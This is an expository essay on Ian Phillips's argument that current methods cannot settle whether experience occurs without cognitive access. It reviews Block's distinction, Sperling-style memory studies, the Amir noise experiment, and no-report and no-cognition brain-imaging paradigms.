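# Ian Phillips on the methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness and the reliance on report

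## The puzzle and the rival views of experience and access

The philosopher Ian Phillips holds a joint chair in philosophy and in psychological and brain sciences at Johns Hopkins University. In *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, Phillips (2018) argued that scientists know neither whether people can have experiences they cannot think about, act on or report, nor how to find out.

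The question rests on a distinction that the philosopher Ned Block made famous. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, complained that people use "consciousness" for several different things and then reason as if it named only one. Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. Block thought that no one could define this without circularity, and that the best one can do is point to examples, such as seeing, hearing, tasting and being in pain. A state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning, speech and the rational control of action. Block gave speech the least weight because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees can have access-conscious states even though they don't speak.

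In Block's everyday example, you are deep in conversation when, at noon, you realise that a pneumatic drill outside has been digging up the street for some time. Block holds that you experienced the noise all along but gained cognitive access to it only at noon. A doubter will answer that your auditory system registered the drill earlier but you began to hear it only at noon. It is hard to see how your report could settle the matter, because you already have access to the noise by the time you give it.

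Block also imagined the reverse, access without experience. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the primary visual cortex, insist that they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet guess well about what is there when made to choose between two options. Suppose such a patient learned to prompt himself, so that the thought "there is a horizontal line" came to him without any visual experience. He would have access to the line without experiencing it. Block knew of no real patient like this, and he offered the case only to show that the two concepts differ. Whether experience or access ever in fact occurs without the other is a separate question, and most of the debate has been about whether there can be experience without access.

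### The puzzle

Researchers who want to find out what happens in the brain when someone has an experience have to start from cases where everyone agrees on whether a volunteer consciously saw, for example, a face. They sort these cases by what she says or deliberately does. But if she says that she sees a face, she also shows that the content of her state is available for speech, and presumably for reasoning and action. If she says that she saw nothing, this is as much evidence that she lacked access as that she lacked the experience.

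So the agreed cases involve either both experience and access or neither. Collecting more cases won't produce agreed cases of experience without access, because any evidence that convinced everyone the experience was there would also be a sign of access. The methodological puzzle is how anyone could establish, from this starting point, whether experience ever occurs without access.

Phillips took the puzzle from Block, who illustrated it in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007) with a patient, G.K., whose brain injury had left him with visual extinction. G.K. could identify a single object on either side, but with objects on both sides he identified only the one on the right and said that he did not see the other. The neuroscientist Geraint Rees scanned him during such trials. When G.K. denied seeing a face on the left, the fusiform face area,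 a patch of the temporal lobe that responds strongly to faces, was almost as active as when he reported one. Two hypotheses predict this denial. G.K. may have experienced a face without knowing it, or activity in that area may be only part of what experiencing a face requires, with the missing part being the machinery that would have let him report it.

More brain scanning does not obviously help, since a brain signature of experience earns its credentials from cases in which people could report.

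Chemists study the water they can get at and draw conclusions about water too far away for any signal from it to reach us, because they are already sure that human access to water molecules is no part of what water is. Few people are sure of the corresponding claim about experience. Block distinguished what a thing contains from what it causally requires. Bananas need light and air to grow, but light and air are not ingredients of a banana. Experience might likewise need access without containing it, and the dispute is over whether access is an ingredient. Block also warned that defining "conscious" would not remove the problem, because one could still ask whether what it is like to have an experience includes the processes that let us report it.

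Block was nonetheless optimistic. At the 2012 meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, he bet that the dispute would be over within the decade. Phillips opened his paper with the bet six years later and observed that no consensus had emerged. The decade has since ended, and *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026) still describes the question as one of the field's central disputes. Phillips's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a published debate between him and Block on unconscious perception and a prize they shared in 2021.

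### The access hypothesis

Phillips reduces the dispute to a single condition. According to the access hypothesis, a state with content *p* (for instance, that a drill is at work outside) is conscious only if *p* is directly available to its subject for a wide range of cognitive tasks, such as reporting that *p*, reasoning from it and acting on it. "Directly" means that the subject could use the content without further processing. The condition is only a necessary one, so someone can accept it and still think that experience requires more than access.

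A stronger version of the hypothesis requires that the subject actually use the content, and a weaker one drops the word "directly". If the noise of the drill was available before noon only on condition that you turned your attention to it, the hypothesis as Phillips states it implies that you did not yet experience it, while the weaker version allows that you did.

The access hypothesis can be stated in terms of a division that the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache had made in 2001. On their theory, the brain contains a global neuronal workspace, a network of cells with long fibres that takes up a selected piece of information and broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. They sorted the information in the nervous system into three sets. The first is permanently inaccessible. The second, I2, is in contact with the workspace and would enter it if the person attended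 to it. The third, I3, is in the workspace now. On the access hypothesis, only I3 is conscious. Dehaene and his colleagues call I2 "preconscious", but Block thinks it can already be experience.

Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, makes a similar distinction in anatomical terms. His theory concerns recurrent processing, in which higher visual areas send signals back to the lower areas that feed them. At what he calls stage 3, these loops stay within the occipital and temporal lobes, towards the back of the brain, and cannot directly drive the functions that a report needs. At stage 4 they spread to frontal and parietal areas and can drive those functions. The access hypothesis says that experience requires stage 4, and Lamme rejects it because he places experience at stage 3.

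Researchers now distinguish sensory theories, on which processing in sensory areas can be enough for experience, from cognitive theories, on which experience also needs something like global broadcast. Supporters of both accept that the brain can hold information that it has processed in some depth but not yet made generally available. They disagree about whether having such information involves any experience.

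### Rich experience does not refute the hypothesis

Block's best-known argument against the access hypothesis draws on a 1960 experiment by George Sperling. Subjects saw arrays of letters so briefly that they could name only about four, yet they said they had seen all or almost all of them. Block concluded that the access hypothesis is false because experience overflows access, meaning that people experience more at a moment than they can cognitively access.

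Rich experience would be a problem for the hypothesis only if we also assume that having access to something means holding it in working memory, the short-term store for information in current use, and that working memory can hold only about four items. Philosophers have rejected each of these assumptions.

Peter Carruthers accepts that working memory is small but denies that it is the only form of access. On his account, access is global broadcast, which can happen in two ways. In working memory, the stimulus has gone and attention alone sustains the broadcast, which can carry very little. While the stimulus is still there, signals from the senses support the broadcast, and it can carry much more. A person looking at a crowded street could therefore have rich experience and access to all of it. Steven Gross and Jonathan Flombaum challenge the other assumption by treating working memory as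 a continuous resource, with no fixed number of slots, so that the mind can hold more things by giving less of the resource to each.

Phillips calls both proposals controversial and does not rely on either. He uses them only to show that richness is the wrong thing to argue about. Even if one of them is correct, it is still an open question whether the states outside the broadcast, however many there are, are experiences.

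### The case for each side

Block supports the sensory side with an argument about method as well as an appeal to how things seem. He thinks the puzzle contains a fallacy, like that of supposing we can't find out how inaccurate our measurements are because we would have to measure the inaccuracy. Astronomers can measure the moon's diameter by several techniques, model the error in each, test the models, and stop when the predictions fit. Every measurement remains open to question, but the results are consistent with one another. Block says we should likewise look for the theory that makes the best sense of all the data, including reports and brain recordings. That theory may treat experience like water, as something whose nature does not include our access to it. Our initial uncertainty about this is no objection, since it is itself open to revision. Block concedes that nobody can explain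 why a given brain state goes with a given experience, and that one might reasonably doubt whether inference to the best explanation works across such a gap.

Lamme takes the blunter approach of defining consciousness as recurrent processing. In Block's account, Lamme considers a split-brain patient, whose two hemispheres have lost their main connection. The patient says that he does not see a picture shown on his left, then draws it with his left hand. Lamme says that whether we trust what the patient says or what he draws depends on what we already believe about language and consciousness. He would rather give neuroscience priority over such intuitions. Block adds that Lamme defends his definition as the only way to put the subject on a scientific footing, without claiming that it is correct. A cognitive theorist can propose a different definition with the same confidence.

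On the other side, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on research into a language model, say that for information to enter the workspace is for us to be conscious of it, "nothing more, nothing less". They have considerable evidence about what happens in the brain when information enters. When a stimulus crosses the threshold of awareness, activity rises suddenly after about 250 milliseconds and amplifies itself into a sustained state across the prefrontal cortex and many other regions. A subliminal stimulus produces a small wave of activity in specialised circuits that then dies away. A stimulus exactly at threshold can have either effect, varying from trial to trial. The theory also explains why report is such a good guide to consciousness, since the systems that produce speech are among those that receive the broadcast.

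A sensory theorist can accept all of this as a discovery about access. Dehaene and Naccache describe what they measure as consciousness "in the functional sense". They need a further argument to draw a conclusion about experience, and the one they offer is philosophical. They argue that the feeling that something has been left out will fade as the mechanism becomes clear, and that talk of "what it is like" often turns out, when pressed, to hide a residual dualism or vitalism. Dennett had argued similarly in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* (2001). He wrote that global accessibility *is* consciousness, rather than the cause of some further condition, much as being famous is having many people know about you. If Dennett is right, the puzzle disappears, but on philosophical rather than experimental grounds.

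The psychologist Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett (2011) also gave a quicker argument, that theories separating experience from cognitive function are "inherently unfalsifiable and beyond the scope of science" because nobody can investigate a conscious state to which there is no access. This tempting argument sounds like the methodological puzzle, but it goes further by concluding that such theories are unscientific.

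Phillips answers that this argument counts at most against experience that has no function whatever, and a critic of the access hypothesis need not believe in that. Cohen and Dennett themselves count emotional reactions as functions that could reveal an experience, and an emotional reaction is not a cognitive task of the kind the hypothesis mentions. A critic might also hold that some experiences are available only indirectly, after a shift of attention, and indirect availability is still a functional property. Phillips adds in an endnote that it is just as unclear how anyone could confirm or falsify the claim that experience *requires* access. If two theories fit the data and no data favour either, he says, the rational response is humility. He qualifies this with "absent *a priori* strictures", which matters because someone who thinks, as Dennett did, that the very idea of experience over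 and above access is confused has a reason for taking sides that does not come from the data. Phillips's point about symmetry does not address that reason.

Block uses the term "epistemic correlationism" for the view that a patient like G.K. might be having an experience but that scientists could never find out. Phillips's humility does not go that far. He says nobody has shown that the access hypothesis lies beyond empirical investigation, and his complaint is about present data and methods.

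### Settling it by definition

In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* (2025), Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues suggested that the two camps may only seem to disagree because Block had set up the question badly. They propose that phenomenality and access are two necessary conditions for consciousness rather than two kinds of it. Information must have the right format to feel like something, which makes it "potentially" phenomenal, and some mechanism must access it. If either condition fails, the processing is unconscious, so the drill before noon was only a potential experience.

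Mudrik and colleagues suspect that sensory and cognitive theories of consciousness will both prove correct about different parts of one process, as two rival theories of colour vision did. One explained colour vision by three types of receptor and the other by opposed pairs of colours, and after a long rivalry they turned out to describe successive stages. Mudrik and colleagues read the evidence on consciousness as favouring neither camp outright, since experiments that remove the need to report reduce activity in prefrontal cortex but in most cases do not abolish it. On their view, sensory theories would explain what gives an experience its particular character, and cognitive theories would explain why there is an experience at all. Most current theories would then explain one of these conditions well but lack an account of the other. Researchers would therefore do better to test rival accounts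 of access against each other, and rival accounts of phenomenal content against each other, than to keep testing sensory theories against cognitive ones.

They anticipate two objections. The first is that the new definition is mere wordplay, and they reply that it changes what a theory has to explain. The second is that it settles the debate in favor of the cognitive side, and they reply that it makes cognitive theories incomplete too. But they grant that the two sides are not equally incomplete, because most cognitive theorists have merely neglected phenomenal character, whereas sensory theorists explicitly deny that consciousness needs access.

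In *In defense of a distinction* (2026), Phillips calls this proposal "a partisan coup, not a negotiated peace", because it writes into the definition of consciousness something that sensory theorists reject. Block may be wrong that experience occurs without access, but a stipulation cannot show that he is. Phillips also cannot find the alleged confusion, since Block's distinction can be restated in terms of conditions. Some states meet the condition that there is something it is like to be in them, some meet the condition that their content is cognitively available, and Block claims that a state could meet one without the other. Mudrik and colleagues agree that the two concepts differ. They argue that a state with no possible influence on behaviour would be unconscious, but this repeats Cohen and Dennett's argument and has the same gap.

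Phillips also denies that the replacement is new. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel had already separated what makes an experience the particular experience it is from what makes it an experience at all, and Block himself draws a parallel distinction for brain activity. Phillips thinks these are good distinctions, but says they differ from Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. If the field used "phenomenal" and "access" for them, it would need new words for Block's question.

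He seems to be right about this, and the proposal's loose use of "access" weakens it further. At one point Mudrik and colleagues ask only that the information have "at least a minimal influence" on thought or behaviour. A sensory theorist might accept that, since a state that never becomes generally available could still influence behaviour slightly. Elsewhere their examples of access are global broadcast and the other mechanisms of the cognitive theories. The definition leaves the access hypothesis undecided if access means minimal influence, but assumes it if access means one of these mechanisms. The practical advice about which theories to test against which still stands, and a researcher can follow it without redefining anything.

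Neither Mudrik's group nor Block appears to have published a reply. All four researchers also signed recommendations for better experiments on unconscious processing, with François Stockart as first author. In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science* (2026), Phillips asks what would happen if every laboratory adopted them. He welcomes most of them but expects "only modest progress and minimal consensus". The sensory theorist and the cognitive theorist would each still have a consistent account of everything the subjects said and did.

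## Memory experiments and the claim that we experience more than we can report

Block's overflow argument starts from the results of Sperling (1960), *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, which set out to measure how much people take in from a single glimpse. Sperling flashed cards of letters at five trained subjects for a twentieth of a second and asked them to write down everything on each card. They averaged a little over four correct no matter how many more symbols a card held, and making the flash as long as half a second did not help.

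Sperling took this for a limit on memory, and he avoided it by asking subjects to report only a sample of each card. Some cards had twelve letters and digits in three rows of four. Just after the card vanished, a high, middle or low tone told the subject which row to write down. Subjects got about three of the four symbols right. They could not have known which row Sperling would ask for, so they must have had about three symbols available from every row. Multiplying the exact average by three gave 9.1 symbols out of 12, whereas the same people managed only 4.3 when he asked for the whole card. This advantage faded when the tone came a second late, and subjects then got only 38% of the row right, which works out at between four and five symbols for the card.

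These figures concern information, so to infer overflow from them, Block also relies on the subjects' insistence that they had seen nearly everything. The figures seem to support that insistence, since detailed information about every row was present before the tone sounded. Block concludes that subjects experienced nearly all the letters as particular letters, but that only about four could enter working memory.

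### Phillips's recipe

Phillips has a two-step method for answering arguments of this kind. The first step is to accept, for the sake of argument, whatever the experimenters say about the information the brain stored. The second is to find and deny the premise that leads from stored information to experience, which Phillips calls a bridging assumption. In Sperling's case, the first step grants that people have a large, short-lived visual store, known as iconic memory, from which they can move a few items into a smaller, more stable store. The bridging assumption is that people experience everything in the large store. A defender of the access hypothesis can deny this and say that people experience only the items that reach the smaller store.

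In 2011 Phillips suggested that what we experience in a brief event may not be settled by the time the event is over, so a tone could affect which letters someone experienced even though the card had already gone. On this "postdictive" reading, a subject who hears the high tone experiences the top row in detail, and would have experienced the bottom row in detail if the tone had been low. It does not follow that she experienced both rows in detail. Block's argument assumes that her experience of the card would have been the same whichever tone followed it.

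### Confidence about fragile memories

Lamme's group in Amsterdam found that a late cue can help for up to about four seconds, much longer than Sperling's tones did. They proposed a further store, fragile memory, which holds roughly twice as much as working memory but loses its contents when a similar picture replaces the first. Other psychologists doubt that this is a separate store. Phillips accepts for the sake of argument that it is, as his recipe requires, and asks whether its contents are conscious.

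Vandenbroucke (2013), in *The quality of perception without attention*, a thesis from the same group, tried to find out by asking students how sure they were of their answers. The students saw white rectangles for 250 milliseconds and tried to remember their orientations. In a second display, one rectangle might have turned through 90 degrees, and a cue marked the one in question. The cue came 50 milliseconds after the first display disappeared to test iconic memory, or one second after to test fragile memory. To test working memory, it came after the second display appeared, when any fragile memory would have been lost. Students said whether the rectangle had changed and whether they were sure, doubtful or guessing. The computer added rectangles when they did well and removed them when they did badly, which kept everyone at about 75% correct. By Phillips's account, students held around ten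 rectangles in the fragile condition and just under six in the working-memory condition.

Students' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well in the fragile-memory condition as in the working-memory condition. In a second experiment, the arrows always turned and students had to say which way. Confidence then separated right answers from wrong ones equally well in both conditions. If the students' information about the extra rectangles had been unconscious, one might expect them to do well without knowing when they were right. Vandenbroucke concluded that the higher capacity of fragile memory reflects conscious information.

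However, students rated their confidence only about the rectangle that the cue had picked out, and the Amsterdam group itself says that a cue makes an item robust and available for report. Accurate confidence about that item shows that the necessary information survived until the cue arrived, but not that the student could have judged any other item accurately without a cue. Phillips points out that the information needed to detect a change in most of the rectangles also survived until the cue. Yet people can't detect changes in most of the rectangles without a cue.

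He also questions whether accurate confidence is a good sign of consciousness at all. Using accurate confidence to argue for overflow is also awkward. If students could judge how reliable their information was about all ten rectangles, they would seem to have some cognitive access to all ten, so theirs would not be a case of experience without access.

Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025), in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, designed an experiment to address the objection about cues. Their 101 participants saw a ring of letters for 250 milliseconds. After a gap of either a quarter of a second or eight seconds, the name of one letter appeared in the centre, so nothing pointed to a location. Participants clicked where that letter had been and rated their confidence. They again coped with more letters after the short gap, but their confidence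 predicted their accuracy less well. Vandenbroucke's second experiment had shown the same pattern for the earliest cue, which led to the suggestion that iconic memory might be partly implicit. This is a problem for the overflow argument, because the surplus Sperling found was in iconic memory.

But the result doesn't refute overflow. Comay and colleagues admit that participants may have judged better after eight seconds because they had longer to reflect on a rich experience, and that they may have located fewer letters because they had forgotten some. Participants' confidence judgments were also still better than chance after the short gap. A believer in overflow can say that people experience more than they can accurately judge, just as they experience more than they can report. If the result had gone the other way, Phillips's objection would arguably have applied again, since naming a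 letter also picks out one item before participants rate it.

### Familiar without having been seen

Defenders of the access hypothesis must still explain what happens to a rectangle that the subject hadn't noticed until the cue marked its place. Cohen and Dennett say that the brain stores it unconsciously until the cue draws attention to it, and that it then becomes conscious. Critics find it implausible that something a person perceived unconsciously could become a conscious memory.

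To get round this, Phillips suggested in 2011 that the earlier rectangle may never become conscious. The brain processes a stimulus more easily if it has recently processed a matching one in the same place, and people can experience this ease as familiarity. A rectangle that has not turned would then look familiar and one that has turned would look wrong, even if the person never experienced the original.

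A result from the Amsterdam group seems to count against this idea. In a version of the task with pictures of everyday objects, participants who noticed a change then had to pick the earlier object from four options, and they did so well above chance. A vague sense that something was different would not have told them what had been there before. Phillips replies that familiarity can explain this too, because participants had been exposed to only one of the four objects, and that one would feel more familiar than the rest. Comay and colleagues are also cautious about the test, because degraded information about the original might be enough to rule out the other three.

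The reply works for tests that offer something to recognise, but not for Sperling's experiment, in which subjects wrote letters onto an empty grid. For that experiment, the defender needs either the postdictive reading or Cohen and Dennett's.

### The same recipe against the access hypothesis

Phillips shows that the recipe works just as well for the other side. His first example is a study that seemed to confirm his own suggestion about late cues. Sergent and colleagues (2013) drew people's attention to a target up to 400 milliseconds after it appeared, and found that people then reported seeing it more often. They concluded that a late cue can make someone consciously see a stimulus she would otherwise have missed.

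A sensory theorist can accept this result but reject the conclusion, saying that people experienced the target with or without the cue, and that the cue only helped them retain the experience long enough to report it. Sergent and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argued that if the cue merely improved memory, it should have turned faint sightings into clearer ones, whereas its main effect was to reduce the number of trials on which people said they had seen nothing. Phillips answers that this assumes memory comes in degrees. If an experience either enters working memory or doesn't, a person whose experience didn't enter will say she saw nothing, so both readings of the result predict the same ratings.

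His other example is a study by Bronfman and colleagues (2014), who used a version of Sperling's task with coloured letters. People could judge how varied the colours were in the rows they had not been told to report, apparently without getting any worse at recalling letters from the cued row. Bronfman's group argued that nobody could judge the variety without experiencing the individual colours. If so, the finding would be new evidence for overflow. The recipe leads to an obvious reply, which both Phillips and Ward and colleagues made. The brain may need to represent each colour to work out how varied they are, but the person may experience only a general impression of many colours. In *Consciousness without report*, Usher, Bronfman and colleagues accept that their earlier data are open to both interpretations.

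Ward and colleagues then tried to show that the second interpretation is correct. They gave participants a finer scale for describing what they had seen, and most reported a general sense of colour without seeing the colours of individual letters. Those who claimed to see individual colours did not appear to judge colour variety any better than those with only a vague sense of colour. Ward's group also reshuffled the colours in the uncued rows on half the trials, keeping the overall variety the same. Nobody noticed the change, though participants still judged the variety equally well.

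To notice that two letters have swapped colours, people have to compare the new colours with the old ones, which they can't do if they haven't kept the old ones. Both sides already agreed that the individual colours never reach working memory. That is enough to explain why people miss the reshuffling, and why they describe only a general sense of colour when asked, whether or not they briefly experienced each letter's colour. The results are therefore weaker evidence against such experience than they appear. Phillips adds that this explanation was not invented after the event. Bronfman's group had already proposed that individual colours do not enter a durable store, so they should have expected what Ward's group found.

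### A noise that people notice when it stops

The experiments described so far measure what people can do with a cue. In *Experiencing without knowing?*, Amir, Assaf and colleagues (2023) tried a more direct approach, close to a laboratory version of Block's pneumatic drill example. Their example is a refrigerator whose hum you notice only when it stops.

Participants heard a mixture of sounds, such as barking dogs and a pure tone, and answered questions about what they could hear. Two thirds of the trials also included quiet pink noise, a soft hiss. The other sounds dropped out one by one until only the hiss remained, and participants then answered the question "do you hear something?" Next the hiss stopped, and participants said whether they had noticed any change. Finally, they heard two hisses and chose the one that had been playing.

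On most trials with the noise, people heard it while it was on. On 20% they neither heard it nor noticed it stop. On about 12% they denied hearing anything, usually with some confidence, but then noticed it stop. Many participants had very few of these critical trials, so Amir and colleagues analysed only the 40 people who had at least four. On these trials, people gave roughly 2.4 right answers for every wrong one when choosing between the two hisses. When they had also failed to notice the noise stop, they did no better than chance.

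Amir and colleagues conclude that people had experienced the noise without having access to it, and gained access only once it stopped. They give two reasons for thinking this was more than unconscious processing. First, participants said they realised that they had been hearing the noise all along. Second, unconscious processing should have helped participants just as much on trials where they missed the noise stopping, since the same noise was playing, but it did not. A second experiment tested whether people could work out what the noise had been like from hearing it cut off. They chose at chance with bursts of 30 or 40 milliseconds, and beat chance with 50 milliseconds but did less well than in the first experiment. Eisenkoeck (2023), in the short research highlight *Cognitive psychology*, called the evidence compelling.

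This experiment came five years after Phillips's paper, so the following explanation extends his argument to a case the paper does not discuss. On this explanation, the auditory system registers the hiss and keeps a record of what it was like, but the person does not hear it. When the hiss stops, the change attracts her attention, the record becomes available to her, and she has the impression of a noise that has just ended. She will sincerely say that she had been hearing it, since that is how it now seems to her.

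The comparison with the other trials does not rule this out. The noise was the same, but on one set of trials the person noticed it stop, and noticing may have made the stored record available. Or her auditory system may have registered the hiss more strongly on some trials, making her both more likely to notice it stop and better at choosing. The difference between the two kinds of trial was also small and only just statistically significant. The second experiment shows that a very short burst leaves too little information to guide the choice, but a hiss playing throughout a trial could leave a much fuller record, conscious or not.

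One can also doubt that access was absent. Over the first four trials with the noise, participants more often denied hearing it and then noticed it stop than heard it while it was playing. After that the pattern reversed. Perhaps some of them had not yet learned that a faint background hiss counted as "something". Amir and colleagues deny that misunderstanding explains the denials, because they continued despite long practice. That is a fair answer for the later trials.

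They acknowledge that the main difficulty is ruling out unconscious processing, which may be impossible because nobody agrees on a marker that would distinguish it from experience without access. Mudrik, the study's senior researcher, has since changed position, though no new result has overturned this one. In 2025, Mudrik and colleagues proposed counting content without access as unconscious.

### What a reply that always works can show

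A reply that works against every experiment should arouse some suspicion. The data may leave the question open, as Phillips thinks. Or neither side may have said precisely enough when stored information becomes experience for any result to count against its view.

The second diagnosis has some merit. Defenders of the access hypothesis have offered three accounts of what a late cue does that are not equivalent. If people could draw the cued rectangle from memory, with no second display for comparison, familiarity would not explain how. The postdictive reading needs a limit on how late a cue can act, because changing what you experience within 400 milliseconds is quite different from changing it four seconds later. Sensory theorists should say whether people experience everything in iconic memory or only some of it, and what they would count as evidence against their answer.

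The views are vague, and more precise versions would let experimenters eliminate some of them. But if the familiarity account failed, its defenders could adopt Cohen and Dennett's, on which the cue makes a stored item conscious. To exclude that account, an experimenter would need a sign of experience that was present before the cue and that both sides accepted. According to the methodological puzzle, we have no such sign. More precision would therefore probably settle which account of late cues is right without refuting the access hypothesis.

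Sensory theorists can point out that Sperling's subjects said they saw all the letters, which their opponents have to explain away. A popular explanation is "inflation", meaning that people overestimate how much detail they see. Comay and colleagues tested for inflation and expected people to be more confident after the short gap, but in their main analysis found them less confident. They warn that their task required people to identify letters precisely, whereas inflation is usually found in peripheral vision. A defender of the access hypothesis could also argue that subjects experienced letters all over the card without experiencing which letters they were, and that "I saw them all" is a natural way to say so.

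The Amsterdam group also argues that the contents of fragile memory are organised in the way that experience is. People remember shapes better if the shapes form an illusory triangle, whose edges viewers see although none are drawn, and this advantage appears in both fragile and working memory. The group could infer from this that the contents of fragile memory are experienced if only experience could produce such organisation. Amir and colleagues observe that some theories assume this and others reject it, and at least one study claims that the brain processes this illusion unconsciously.

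Block would object to considering the experiments separately, because he wants the theory that makes the best sense of all the data. Phillips's recipe deals with one bridging assumption at a time, so it does not show that sensory and cognitive theories would explain the data as a whole equally well.

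## Brain studies that remove report, or try to remove thought

In every memory experiment, people have to say or choose something, and by then they have access to whatever they are reporting. In no-report paradigms, researchers track what someone perceives by other signs, such as eye movements, and don't ask for a report during the measurement. Tsuchiya and colleagues, who argued for this approach in 2015, concluded from such studies that frontal brain areas seem "neither necessary nor sufficient for conscious perception". Many researchers assume that cognitive access depends on frontal areas. If both they and Tsuchiya's group are right, the access hypothesis is false.

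### Rivalry and replay

Most of these studies use binocular rivalry. When one eye is shown a face and the other a house, people usually see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, with brief patchy mixtures in between, rather than a blend of the two. The pictures stay the same throughout, so brain activity that changes in step with the alternation can't be just a response to the pictures. Block's *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* (2019) gives the usual explanation. Cells that represent the face and cells that represent the house inhibit each other. One group dominates, weakens as it adapts, and gives way to the other, while random noise makes the timing unpredictable.

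Early scanning studies found strong frontal and parietal activity when perception switched. Many researchers concluded that the back of the brain supplies the content of an experience and the front makes it conscious. However, the participants were reporting what they saw, so they had to notice each switch, decide what they were now seeing and respond. Frontal areas help with all of these tasks.

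Frässle and colleagues (2014) found a way to tell what people were seeing without asking them to report it. They showed one eye a grating drifting left and the other a grating drifting right. When people see stripes drift to the left, their eyes follow slowly and then jerk back, a reflex called optokinetic nystagmus. The direction of the slow movement therefore shows which grating someone is seeing. The team also used pupil size as a sign. *Perceptual Rivalry* describes an experiment in which ten observers had smaller pupils while they saw the brighter of two rival gratings than while they saw the dimmer one, although both gratings stayed on display. Frässle's team checked the eye movements against people's reports, and scanned people both when they reported the switches and when they only watched.

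The team also used a "replay" condition, in which the display actually changed from one grating to the other, so that people saw much the same sequence without any rivalry. They subtracted the activity at replayed switches from the activity at rivalry switches. This left a clear difference in frontal areas when people reported. The frontal difference shrank when they only watched, and most of the remaining difference was further back in the brain. Naber and Brascamp (2015), in *Is the Frontal Lobe Involved in Conscious Perception?*, describe the frontal response as "strongly diminished". The title of Frässle's paper makes a stronger claim, that frontal activity relates to introspection and action "but not to perception".

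The results were less clear-cut than that title suggests. Phillips points out in an endnote that the difference disappeared from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex but not from the frontal eye fields or the inferior frontal gyrus. He allows that the remaining difference could be an effect of the switches, since a change in what you see may draw your attention even when you have nothing to report.

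### What the subtraction removes

Phillips argues that even if every difference in frontal activity disappeared when people stopped reporting, this would not show that experience can occur without frontal activity.

Researchers introduced replay to find out what causes a switch. An area that starts the switches should be more active in rivalry than in replay, where changes in the display cause them. The access hypothesis is instead about what an experience consists of. People experience moving stripes in both conditions, so any activity that the experience itself requires should occur in both, and subtracting one condition from the other will remove it.

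Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Suppose we measure the rise in activity at each switch in three brain areas.

| Area | Rivalry | Replay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual area that starts rivalry switches | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Frontal area that people need in order to experience the new direction | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Frontal area that plays no part | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An experimenter who looks only at the last column can't tell the two frontal areas apart.

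Frontal areas could also matter without showing any response to switches. Phillips uses a distinction between the core and the total neural correlate of a conscious state. The total correlate is all the brain activity that together guarantees the experience, whatever else is happening. The core correlate is the part that makes the experience the particular one it is, such as seeing leftward rather than rightward motion. Frontal areas would belong to the core if some of their cells had to fire for leftward motion and others for rightward motion, and that difference would cancel out as in the table. Frontal activity that is the same whichever way the stripes seem to move could still belong to the total correlate, if activity in visual areas amounts to an experience only while the frontal activity continues. Even a direct comparison of leftward with rightward percepts, with no replay involved,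 would not reveal its role.

Phillips also warns that access may not depend on frontal areas. Dehaene and Naccache wrote in 2001 that they saw no need to suppose that any single area is active in every conscious state. People may also be able to do simple working-memory tasks without frontal activation.

Frässle's experiment gives some reason to share this doubt. The people who only watched could presumably have said at any moment which way the stripes were moving, without first having to turn their attention to them, because they had nothing else to look at. Phillips counts that as access, even if they never used the information. So if their frontal areas really did nothing, the natural conclusion is that access doesn't need frontal activity. Showing that these people had experience without access would take a further argument.

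### Bored monkeys and inconspicuous switches

Block also thinks that no-report studies fall short, but for another reason. By 2019 researchers could tell what monkeys were seeing from activity in their prefrontal cortex, even though the monkeys made no report. This seemed to support cognitive theories. Block replied that these monkeys spend hours watching gratings move up and down with nothing to do except keep their eyes on the display. A bored monkey might well think about the direction of motion it sees, and the electrodes could be picking up those thoughts.

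Block was not worried about daydreaming, because daydreams would not line up with one percept or the other. But Duman, Ehmann and colleagues (2022), in *The No-Report Paradigm*, argue that people with little to do will drift between the display and their own thoughts, so no-report studies may be measuring disengagement. Block is right about comparisons between two percepts. However, Frässle's team also compared people who were reporting with people who were not, and daydreaming could easily be more common among those who were not. Some of the frontal activity may be missing in passive viewers because they spent less time taking in the stripes.

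Block concluded that researchers need a no-cognition paradigm. Nobody can stop a person or a monkey from thinking, so he asked only that thought not differ systematically between the two percepts. He believed that Brascamp, Blake and Knapen (2015) had already achieved this in *Negligible fronto-parietal BOLD activity accompanying unreportable switches in bistable perception*, although they had set out to learn whether frontal activity causes switches or results from them.

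Brascamp and colleagues showed each eye a different pattern of jittery dots. In each pattern, 40% of the dots moved coherently, and the direction changed every 300 milliseconds. The average motion in one eye was at right angles to that in the other. When the dots in the two eyes had different colours, people easily noticed when their perception switched from one eye's pattern to the other's. When the colours matched, a switch looked like another of the constant changes of direction, and people detected switches about eight times less often, which was not significantly better than chance. In the scanner, switches between differently coloured patterns came with a clear frontal response, but the researchers detected no such response for patterns of the same colour.

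Brascamp's team tested whether people saw a mixture of the two patterns when the colours matched, with no rivalry, by giving the two eyes different numbers of dots. People tended to judge the density to be that of one eye's pattern, not a combination of both. Block inferred that their experience was switching, mostly without their noticing, and that the switches had no counterpart in frontal brain activity. He took this as some evidence for sensory theories, but admitted that fMRI might be too coarse to detect such small changes.

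Phillips and Morales, in *The Fundamental Problem with No-Cognition Paradigms* (2020), accept Block's criticism of no-report studies but reject his solution. The design prevents thoughts specifically about rivalry switches, but people can still think about the changes they see. The dots really change direction every 300 milliseconds, or ten times in three seconds, and a rivalry switch adds at most one more change that looks just like the others. Brascamp's team compared periods with and without a switch. Frontal areas could have responded strongly to every change in both kinds of period and still shown no measurable difference.

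Phillips and Morales think this problem is general. To match people's thoughts across two conditions, an experimenter has to make the conditions indistinguishable in some relevant way. But then the conditions look the same, so every theory predicts the same frontal activity for both.

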